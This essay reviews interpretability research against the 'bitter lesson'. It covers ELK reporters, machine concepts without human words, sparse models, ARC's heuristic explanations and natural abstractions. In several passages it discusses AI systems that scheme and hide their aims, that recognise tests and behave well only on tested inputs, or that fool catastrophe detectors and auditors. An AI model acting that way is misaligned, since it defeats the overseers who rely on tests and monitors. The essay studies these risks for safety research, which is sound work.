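Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has computed about the diamond into human terms. For instance, the predictor might have no variable for "the diamond is in the room" and instead track what is at every position (x, y, z). The translator would then find the diamond's position and check whether it lies inside the vault. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the plan and the predicted video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

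| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | no | no | no | no |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera, then takes it | no | no | no | no |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | no | none that is reliable | no | yes |

The first three situations can go into the training data because people can tell what happened, but the reporters agree on all three. The fourth situation is the one that matters, and nobody can label it correctly.

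More data of the same kind doesn't help, as a little probability theory shows. Each labelled example changes the odds between the two reporters by a factor:

new odds = old odds × P(label | translator) / P(label | simulator).

An example that both reporters label correctly multiplies the odds by 1, so even a billion such examples leave the odds unchanged. If people sometimes make mistakes, every mislabelled example shifts the odds towards the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the translator does not.

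Better data would rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. A person could plan the tampering and then label the result, because the planner knows about a trick that an observer would miss. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful observer who checks for every trick a human could invent. AI assistants could teach people new science so that they could label more cases, but the reporter could then imitate the best-informed person and still miss tampering that relies on something the predictor has learned and people have not.

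Christiano and colleagues expect such gaps because gradient descent may acquire knowledge more efficiently than any process that people can follow. In their example, a future system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take much more compute to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. Here the bitter lesson works against interpretability, because if general learning beats human understanding with the same compute, the predictor will contain knowledge that the explainers lack.

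Another approach is to make training favor the translator when both reporters fit the data. The translator seems simpler, since it only has to find human concepts in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator's size can grow with the predictor's, while the simulator's doesn't. Suppose, hypothetically, that the simulator always takes 100 pages to describe, while the translator takes 10 for a small predictor and 1,000 for a huge one. A preference for the shorter description would then pick the translator for the small predictor and the simulator for the huge one.

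Penalising slow reporters is more promising, because the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that this would work with a cleverly chosen dataset. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters for giving different answers. But a reporter could earn that reward without answering honestly, by responding to any hidden difference between the two worlds, whether or not it concerns the diamond.

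All of this is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work in every situation they can imagine, and they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They also say that the simplest method could plausibly produce an honest reporter, since the predictor already contains the answer and translating it may be the most natural thing to learn. So their argument shows that human labels do not guarantee honest reports, but how often training goes wrong is an empirical question.

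Some weak evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. Jakkli and colleagues tested an activation oracle on logic puzzles, and it answered much as someone reading the same neutral words might, whether or not the puzzle could be solved. But this only loosely matches the human simulator, because the activations may not have contained the missing fact.

The diamond example supports step 3 of the exemption argument but gives little support to step 4, that people must keep supplying the concepts. In the example, they have already supplied "diamond", "room" and thousands of labels that use those words. They lack a way to make training connect the words to the predictor's knowledge, and the proposed solutions, such as penalties on computing time, are general. The Center's later work relies even less on human concepts. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes to detect when the predictor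 expects to see a diamond for an unusual reason, which might be possible without translating the reason.

### Concepts with no human word

In the vault example, people at least know what to ask. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider concepts that people don't have and so could not ask about. They picture human concepts as a set H and machine concepts as a set M, which overlaps H but also includes concepts outside it.

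Hewitt and colleagues' main example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move, AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, surprised expert players, and the program went on to win. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo made the move because of a general pattern in the position that people don't yet understand. If an interpreter has to describe that pattern in existing Go terms, it will probably pick the closest term, and readers won't know what the description leaves out.

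The same can happen with concepts that look familiar. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The label fits fairly well, but the unit may differ systematically from human ideas of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write it as sentiment_M, to remind researchers that they have found a machine concept that overlaps with a human one. They argue that people are biased towards seeing human-like things in networks, and a familiar label makes the bias worse.

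Hewitt and colleagues also argue that the bitter lesson may not close the gap between human and model concepts by itself. Those who expect it to close say that larger models share more concepts with people, as the progress from barely coherent paragraphs to good essays and code seems to show. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this overlap may grow only while models are approaching human ability. A superhuman system can do things that people don't know how to do, so its concepts are likely to move away from ours again. They also point to adversarial examples, in which small and apparently meaningless changes to an input completely alter a model's response. Their prediction that the gap will widen again is reasonable, but they don't measure the gap.

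The argument is weaker against the view that existing words are enough because a long description can stand in for a missing word. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but object that it would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a real drawback, but it means that lacking a word makes a concept hard to discuss rather than impossible to understand.

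Some of the best-understood networks fit this weaker version. Nobody had a name for the modular addition algorithm before Nanda and colleagues found it, but a page of trigonometry is enough to explain it. Templeton and colleagues mention a network trained on the board game Othello. It represented whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, rather than whether the piece was black or white, as researchers had first assumed. They hadn't expected that concept, but they could describe it in ordinary words.

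The Othello case also counts against having people supply the concepts. A probe for black and white pieces builds in the wrong concept, which a method that learns its own features avoids. If M extends beyond H, a list of human concepts is the wrong starting point, and general methods have a better chance of finding what M contains. Hewitt and colleagues themselves propose inventing new words and learning some of their meanings by gradient descent.

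They do identify a job that computation can't finish by itself, since a person still has to learn the new concept. They note that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still lack a satisfactory understanding of how it works. People could likewise have a complete map of a neural network's circuits without understanding the network well.

### Training for readability

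In *Why Not Just Train For Interpretability?* (2025), an essay written as a dialogue, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues against most attempts to make networks readable by rewarding readability directly in training.

The first suggestion in the dialogue is to build networks out of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Wentworth replies that people have already tried this with random forests, which combine many such trees and were popular in the 2000s. Random forests perform poorly by today's standards, and they are hard to interpret in much the same way neural networks are, although people can often find some readable structure inside.

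Wentworth argues that the world has its own ontology, a natural way of dividing it into parts, and that networks trained on the world learn it. A designer who insists on trees, or on a particular kind of sparsity, is guessing at that ontology. Wentworth compares this to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. If the map is wrong, the designer can't correct it without looking at the city.

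The dialogue's second character replies that a rough guess could be improved by trial and error. Wentworth answers that a wrong guess produces a mess, so the designer learns only one bit, that the guess was wrong. Even one bit is an overestimate. If one design in a million is right, finding it takes about 20 bits of information, but testing a random design yields only about 0.00002 bits on average, because the designer already expects it to fail.

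Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, contradict those figures' assumption that every wrong design is equally useless. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights, the numbers that connect one part of a network to another, to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed as much of each model as they could while keeping it accurate on one of 20 simple tasks. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

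One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quoted text. The whole circuit has nine connections. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

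Correctly predicting a mistake nobody had seen is much better evidence than a plausible label. But Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple for the three they explained by hand, and each took a researcher about a day. The number of connections is also only a proxy for whether a person can understand a circuit. Even so, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the weights left in sparse models one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

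In a comment on Wentworth's essay, one of the researchers behind the sparse models argued that progress doesn't require a nearly perfect guess. SAEs assume only that few features are active at once, and they already find features that seem closer to the true ontology than neurons are. Also requiring few connections seems to bring the features closer still. Wentworth's claim about feedback looks too strong, since the size of a circuit gives a designer much more information than a yes or no.

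The essay is more convincing about details. Another commenter trained a model on bacterial DNA, adjusting its architecture over several months to make its neurons readable. The commenter hoped to find one neuron for each of two known 22-letter DNA sequences, but instead found groups of neurons that each responded to one position in a sequence. The neurons were often easy to interpret afterwards, but the commenter could not have guessed beforehand what they would represent.

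Readability can even be scored with a formula. *MonoLoss* (2026) starts from an existing score that estimates whether a feature of an image model stands for one thing by measuring how similar the images that activate it are. The original score required comparing every pair of images, or about 500 billion comparisons for a million images. A rewritten version needs only one pass through the images, which makes it fast enough to optimise during training. But the score is still a proxy for readability, and Templeton and colleagues found with their alternative penalty that improving a proxy can make the features worse.

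Gao and colleagues say that their readable sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and that scaling them past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them readable remains difficult. A commenter estimated that they require 100 to 1,000 times more computation. The researcher who had defended the work thought this was pessimistic, because the team had not tried hard to make it efficient, but did not expect sparse training ever to match the best ordinary training.

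At a fixed level of sparsity, larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret. That counts against a strong version of step 3, because sparsity is a general constraint defined without any human concepts. But a developer who wants the most capable model for a given budget will not use sparsity, because general methods that ignore readability produce more capable models.

### ImageNet and the problem of labels

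The strongest reply to the exemption argument comes from computer vision. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people sorted into categories named after ordinary nouns. Its best-known contest used about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, such as "borzoi". People chose these categories, and nothing in the pixels makes them the right ones. A system succeeded only if its labels matched the ones people had given.

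This did not protect methods built on human knowledge. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, left the correct category out of its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images. The next best entry, which relied on hand-designed features, did so for 26.2 percent. Barez and colleagues recount that when Zeiler and Fergus later looked inside such networks, they found that the early layers had learned to detect edges. Earlier researchers had programmed edge detectors by hand.

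Even if explanations must use human concepts, interpretability may therefore not be exempt from the bitter lesson. Researchers could collect explanations, ask people which ones they understand, and train a system on the answers. "Understandable" would be another human category, like "borzoi", and general learning would be the best way to produce explanations that fit it. This reply seriously weakens the missing-score argument, because audience ratings are a score.

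People could label ImageNet by looking at the pictures. Someone who knows dogs can recognise a borzoi without knowing anything about the network that will learn from the label, and a second person can correct a mistake. But nobody can look at thousands of numbers from the middle of a language model and see that the model assumes the user is a man. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) say that the success of SAEs is hard to measure partly because the true features are unknown. People can still rate how clear and convincing an explanation is, but a system trained on those ratings learns to be convincing, which is the human simulator problem again.

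Researchers can sometimes get labels from what they already know, without having to interpret a model's activations. Zhong and colleagues know which facts determine each model's decisions because they put the decision rule into the model. The LatentQA researchers knew what to expect in a model's activations because they had instructed it to talk like a pirate. Makelov and colleagues build a reference dictionary for a particular task from concepts they already know to be relevant. These labels are as reliable as ImageNet's, but they cover only cases that somebody understood beforehand, like the first three rows of the vault table. They can also be less specific than they seem. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store the rules as decision trees, so they know which rule a model follows but not how its activations represent it.

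Researchers can also change an activation and see what happens, which they can't do with a photograph. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that was active on insecure code. When they set it to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. This is good evidence that the feature is related to bad code. It doesn't show whether the best label is "security flaw", "careless memory handling" or "code that an instructor would use as a warning", since we would expect roughly the same result from all three. More experiments can rule out some of these labels, and computation makes experiments easy to run.

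The difference between images and activations therefore rules out the simplest version of the ImageNet reply, in which people label everything and a network learns the rest. It gives no advantage to human-built methods, because a researcher who names a feature by hand can't see the right answer either. In vision, researchers could use the labels to show that learned features beat hand-designed ones. Interpretability has no such labels for most of what happens inside a model, so a hand-built method could survive just because nobody can show that it is worse. An objective that needs no labels, such as rebuilding an activation from its description, could change that, but only if it also determines what the words in the description mean.

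## The case for explanations that people need not understand

Explanations are hard to score largely because people have to be able to understand them. Some researchers would drop that requirement, which means rejecting step 1 of the exemption argument. Sutton's point that minds are complex gives them a reason, since an explanation that people can follow has to be short. The most radical want a computer to find the explanation and use it without anyone reading it.

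### A terabyte in a paragraph

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott compare the size of a model with the size of an explanation a person can hold in mind. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. An explanation that fits in short-term memory is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, so it would have to compress the model at least a billion times. They argue that if an explanation that short could capture the model's behaviour, a vastly smaller model could probably do the same job.

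Proponents worry most that a simplified explanation will leave out edge cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the situations in which a system does something dangerous. A summary that covers typical behaviour well could therefore be nearly useless for safety.

Their essay also describes explanations that looked right to people but reflected little of how the model worked. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, and the highlighted parts often seem sensible. But a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when some of the classifier's layers were set to random values. This is good evidence against judging an explanation by whether it satisfies people, though it doesn't show that short, faithful explanations are impossible.

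Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, agrees that explanations must leave out more detail as models grow, because too much information overwhelms the reader. But people routinely explain their own behaviour to one another, even though brains are extremely complex. An employee who says "my bus was cancelled and I had to walk" has explained being late without describing any brain activity. The answer works because the question is narrow and both people know the context. Many questions about AI systems can be answered this way, but "Would this model ever try to deceive us?" cannot, because the answer depends on every edge case.

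Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons or circuits. They compare this to meteorology, which predicts the weather without following each molecule. Researchers find the pattern that goes with a property such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it. They don't try to explain the mechanism in detail, but they still have to choose "honesty" as the property to look for, so the approach depends on human concepts at least as much as SAEs do. It could also miss edge cases, since a pattern found in ordinary examples may mean something else in unusual ones.

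Another response is to keep the short summary but calculate how much the missing detail could matter. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that makes the same large-scale predictions. A coarse description of a language model might have one feature for scientists, while a finer one would have separate features for Einstein and Turing. With a reliable limit on the effect of the discarded detail, someone reading the coarse description would know how wrong it might be. This is still a research agenda, and its proponents have yet to work out what "scale" should mean in a neural network.

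### Explanations for a computer to use

The Alignment Research Center wants explanations that nobody has to read. In its *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is written in a formal language and may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm uses the explanation to estimate something people care about, such as how often the network will cause a catastrophe. The terabyte argument does not apply because the explanation does not need to be short.

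A simple example shows why such an explanation would be useful. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. A catastrophe then has probability 10⁻¹⁸, so testing the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ tries to find one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply the results. A person can understand this structure, but the Center expects the structure of real networks to be far too complicated for people to understand.

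The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that mathematical proof is too strict for explaining large networks, though it might seem the obvious kind of explanation to give a computer. Suppose a neuron in an image model detects curves and passes its signal to a later neuron. A proof that the later neuron responds to curves would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the signal. A large network has an enormous number of possible interactions like this, and a proof must allow for the worst case in each, so the final guarantee becomes very weak.

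A heuristic explanation instead assumes there is no hidden structure until someone points it out. Mathematicians reason this way about π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of its decimal digits are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate because nobody knows of a pattern that would make zeros more or less common. If someone found such a pattern, the estimate would change.

### Surprise accounting

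The Center also needed a way to score heuristic explanations. Its answer is surprise accounting, which adds the cost of the explanation to whatever remains surprising about the behaviour once one has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both parts are in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit.

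Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Center, illustrated this with a small circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, feed into both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

With no explanation, each TRUE output is as surprising as the result of a coin flip, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The first clue is that the final gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The surprise of each TRUE output then falls to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

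The positions of the NOT gates in the two halves are also related in a regular way across 15 pairs of connections, which adds another 15 bits to the explanation. Because of this pattern, the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, and the probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125. Finally, each of seven pairs of gates has an AND in one half and an OR in the other, which adds seven bits. The bottom half must then always give the opposite answer to the top half, since "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

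| What the explanation includes | Cost of explanation | Remaining surprise | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

A person can follow this explanation, but its score would be the same if nobody could. The score measures both accuracy and simplicity in bits, so unlike the training objective of an SAE, it needs no coefficient λ to weigh one against the other. But it still depends on an assumption about how likely each gate was to begin with. Counting the OR gate as one bit assumes that AND and OR were equally likely, and the Center had not found a principled way to choose such assumptions.

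The Center hopes to automate the search for explanations. Researchers would choose a general form of explanation with adjustable parameters, and gradient descent would adjust them to reduce the total surprise as the network trains. People would supply the score and the form and use computation to find the content, much as Sutton recommends. The explanation has to develop alongside the network because it could, in principle, be impractical to work out how a finished network works from its weights.

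### Results so far

In 2025 the Center turned to a goal that is easier to measure. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same computation. Running a network on N random inputs gives an average squared error of

Var / N,

where Var is the variance of the network's output. The algorithm has to do at least as well without assuming that the network behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't tried.

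This restriction leads to answers that look odd. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs and the explanation implies an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tried. Sampling would estimate the average at 1, while the Center's kind of algorithm would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, which is almost 0 when n is large. The caution makes sense if a model can recognise tests, because it could then behave well on every input that anyone tries.

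Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of simple, untrained networks with random weights. Their method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each neuron, how neurons vary together, and higher-order statistics that measure departures from a bell curve, all without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

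The advantage was even greater for rare events. Sampling a network a million times will probably miss an event with a probability of one in 100 million. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that, using a similar amount of computation, the new method sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30 percent. But the method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for real hardware.

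Depth is a more serious problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), which invites outsiders to improve the method, acknowledges that it breaks down as networks get deeper. The first round used networks 32 layers deep. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with help from a language model, reports that carefully chosen samples worked best. One new method in the Center's style had 77 percent less error than a version of Wu and colleagues' method, but still about eight times the error of a leading sampling method. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes a second round with wider networks only 16 layers deep, which should suit the Center's methods better.

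Trained networks are harder still, because training can make specific higher-order statistics important, and the method would have to track the right ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that this is hard even for tiny networks. For a trained network with 10 parameters, researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 with a handful of operations. The largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters.

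The Center's researchers got stuck on a network with 432 parameters, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. They worked out what several of its neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, and used the idea to build a network by hand that reached 99 percent. But they could not use what they had learned to calculate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as they could by sampling. Many interpretability researchers would count these findings as real progress in understanding, but the explanation is incomplete by the Center's standard. The Center says that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach.

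It might also be hard to get a complete explanation by rewarding it only for explaining why a network performs well. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by former Center researcher David Matolcsi, one participant doubts that an explanation of limited size would reliably cover scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Those aims may contribute nothing to the model's performance in training, so the search could use the limited space to explain other things. The edge-case problem could therefore arise even in explanations that nobody has to read. A researcher who had returned to the Center replied in 2026 that it now had much clearer answers, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

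Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the diamond-vault report and now leads the Center, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the programme depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he gives less than even odds. If the second is false, more computation will keep producing networks faster than it produces explanations of them. Christiano gives the Center about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks a failure might well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

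### AI systems as the readers

The reader of an explanation could also be an AI agent, such as one that audits another model for hidden goals. "Comprehensible" would then mean that the agent does its job better with the explanation than without it. This is easy to measure, because researchers can plant problems in some models and count how many the agent finds. Zhong and colleagues similarly asked GPT-5.1 to work out hidden decision rules, and auditing agents have since used descriptions from natural language autoencoders.

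An AI agent can read far more features than a person can, and developers can run thousands of copies. But language models learned mostly from human writing, so they may be able to use a description in words much more easily than a list of activations. Human concepts would then still be useful, but only because of how the model was trained, and a model trained on activations might not need them.

GPT-5.1's results with SAEs showed that a poor tool does not become useful when an AI reads its output instead of a person. But agents may soon need good tools, because they are starting to do alignment research. Anthropic had agents look for ways to fix failures such as deception. Their best method for fixing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The evidence that the method worked came from tests of the model's behaviour, which do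 not require anyone to understand the model's internal state.

### Checking the checker

The main objection to explanations people can't understand is that people still decide whether to release a system, and they would have to trust the algorithm or agent that reads the explanation. An AI auditor may have the same faults as the model it audits, particularly if one company trained both in similar ways. Christiano describes a situation in which people cannot tell whether their AI assistants are identifying real threats or raising false alarms.

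One reply is that people need to understand only the standard of proof. In computer-checked mathematics, a proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A mathematician can rely on a proof too long for anyone to read, as long as the checker works and the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* compares its estimating algorithm to a proof checker. The checker takes a statement and a proof and decides whether the proof is valid, and the algorithm takes a mathematical expression and arguments about it and produces an estimate.

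People could also require the algorithm to follow rules that they understand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose that it should not be able to predict its own errors:

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0.

Here Y is the unknown quantity, π is the explanation and G(Y | π) is the estimate. Suppose the algorithm estimates that a system will fail 90 times in a million uses, but also calculates from the same explanation that this figure is probably 5 too low. Its estimate should have been 95. A person can see why this rule is reasonable without understanding π, although an algorithm could follow the rule and still be wrong.

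The comparison with proofs is weaker when it comes to trust. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can fail when someone discovers structure that it missed. A proof checker also works even if the person who wrote the proof is dishonest, whereas the Center's algorithm would sometimes have to accept claims that it cannot verify, such as that training happened to select an unusually unlucky network. Verifying such claims would multiply the algorithm's running time by roughly the number of parameters in the model. The Center argues that verification is unnecessary if the procedure is accurate on average across training runs, but people would then have to trust the program that monitored training and wrote the explanation.

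The standard is also unfinished. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says the Center has no clear definition of "mechanistic", the property that is supposed to separate its algorithms from sampling. The Center does want people to understand the algorithms, even if they never read the explanations. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer $30,000 across the two contest rounds for methods that improve the Center's understanding, and say it is less interested in opaque code optimised by language models.

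Even with a perfect checker, people would still have to write the statement to be checked. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, the Center's algorithm needs a precise definition of "catastrophe". *Competing with sampling* suggests using other AI systems as catastrophe detectors, but concedes that a smarter model could fool them, as the thief fools the camera in the diamond vault. The Center's 2026 overview says the most neglected part of the agenda is choosing what to align a model to. People need human concepts to specify what to check, even though the explanation itself may not need them. How hard it is to specify this for a machine depends partly on whether networks already have concepts close to ours.

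## The case that networks already use human concepts

If a network already represents "diamond" much as people do, specifying what an auditing algorithm should look for mostly means finding where the network represents it. Some researchers think networks usually do represent concepts this way, because people's concepts are roughly the ones any good learner would find. They therefore reject step 3 of the exemption argument, the claim that a general objective does not select human concepts however much computation is used.

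Networks may use human concepts because those concepts are in the world, and people and networks discover them independently, or because they are in the training data, which people wrote. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect human concepts in a system that learns from something other than human writing.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who argued that the world has its own ontology, calls the claim the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts:

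1. Most things affect distant things only through a small amount of information.
2. The concepts people use every day are summaries of that information.
3. Many different kinds of learner end up with approximately the same summaries.

A sealed tank of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but an engineer needs only the temperature, volume and amount of gas to predict whether it will burst. Collisions scramble the details of each molecule's path almost at once. A neural network that had to make the same prediction would also benefit from tracking temperature.

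Wentworth and David Lorell later proved a result about when two learners must share a concept. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of a system. They call a variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

The bias of a coin is a good example. Let X₁ be the first million flips and X₂ the next million. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the second million from the first, and either million is enough to estimate the bias very accurately.

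Now suppose a person's concept A meets the first condition and a network's concept B meets the second. B is then a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone. But given A, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant. So A settles the value of B:

H(B | A) = 0,

where H(B | A) is the uncertainty about B that remains for someone who knows A. If both concepts meet both conditions, each determines the other, whatever the learners are made of. A version of the theorem allows the conditions to hold only approximately.

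The theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that a natural latent exists. That seems plausible for temperature but much less clear for sarcasm or legal liability. The theorem also shows only that a translation between the learners' concepts exists, and finding it may be hard. In the diamond vault problem, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the predictor's state determined where the diamond was, but they had difficulty getting training to produce a reporter that translated that state.

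In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed a related idea, the principle of explanatory optimism. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand, and that circuit-tracing interpretability cannot succeed unless something like this is true. The principle is weaker than Wentworth's hypothesis because it allows for concepts that people don't already have but could learn to understand. But it is a conjecture about what the field needs, so researchers' reliance on it is not evidence that it is true.

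### Whether networks converge on one another

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) presents evidence that different networks' representations are converging. It proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are different shadows of the same world.

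To compare two networks, the researchers looked at which inputs each one treats as similar. For an input x, they found the k inputs with the closest activations in network A, did the same for network B, and measured the overlap:

score(x) = |N_A(x) ∩ N_B(x)| / k.

N_A(x) and N_B(x) are the sets of x's neighbours in networks A and B. If a photograph of a harbour has ten neighbours in each network and four appear in both sets, its score is 0.4. With about a thousand photographs, two unrelated networks would score around 0.01 on average.

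Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. In another test, language models received captions from Wikipedia and vision models received the matching pictures. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, even some that had never trained on text.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why models converge. A model that must do many tasks has fewer ways to succeed at all of them, a larger model is more likely to find a solution that others also find, and training tends to favour simple solutions. All three would make convergence a result of scale, so the emergence of human-like concepts would be consistent with the bitter lesson.

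But the agreement between language and vision models reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with most differences unexplained. A picture and its caption also contain different information, so perfect agreement may be impossible.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that common similarity measures can rise just because networks are wider or deeper, even if the networks have nothing more in common. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the inputs to see what score chance alone would produce. After the correction, the convergence seen in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances.

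The remaining result is real but modest, because two networks may both place wolves near dogs and still organise animals in very different ways. Networks could also converge on concepts that people don't have, so agreement among networks would not by itself be evidence against step 3.

### Comparisons with human judgement

A more direct test is to ask people and models the same question. In the odd-one-out task, someone sees three objects, such as a dog, a wolf and a kettle, and picks the one that least belongs. From millions of these choices, researchers can estimate the dimensions that explain them, such as whether something is alive or a tool.

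Du and colleagues (2025) gave this task to two AI models in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects and used them to derive 66 dimensions. People could interpret most of these dimensions, which resembled those behind human choices. This is fairly good evidence that the models sort everyday objects much as people do. But the dimensions were derived from the models' answers, and the models' activations need not have the same ones. A model could give human-like answers because it has read so many human descriptions of objects.

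In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) simulated a vision network's choices from how similar its activations were for different images. Many of the resulting dimensions looked interpretable at first, but on closer inspection they were mostly about visual appearance, while people's dimensions were mostly about meaning. A dimension that seems to stand for "animals" might partly track fur or a green background.

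Language models also seem to match people better on broad categories than on fine distinctions. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on categories. The models grouped items much as people do, but they did poorly at matching human judgments of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Some small, older models matched the human categories better than much larger ones.

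Size has also mattered less than one might expect in vision. In 2023 Muttenthaler and colleagues found that a vision model's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched human odd-one-out choices. Its training data and objective mattered much more. This counts against the idea that computation alone leads to human concepts, but it fits well with the idea that they come from the data.

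### Human knowledge in the training data

Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The "hard" reading is that scale is all anyone needs. The "soft" reading is that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation. Rogers then asks whose knowledge Sutton means. Language models replaced the rules linguists used to write, but they learn from text in which enormous numbers of people have recorded their own knowledge.

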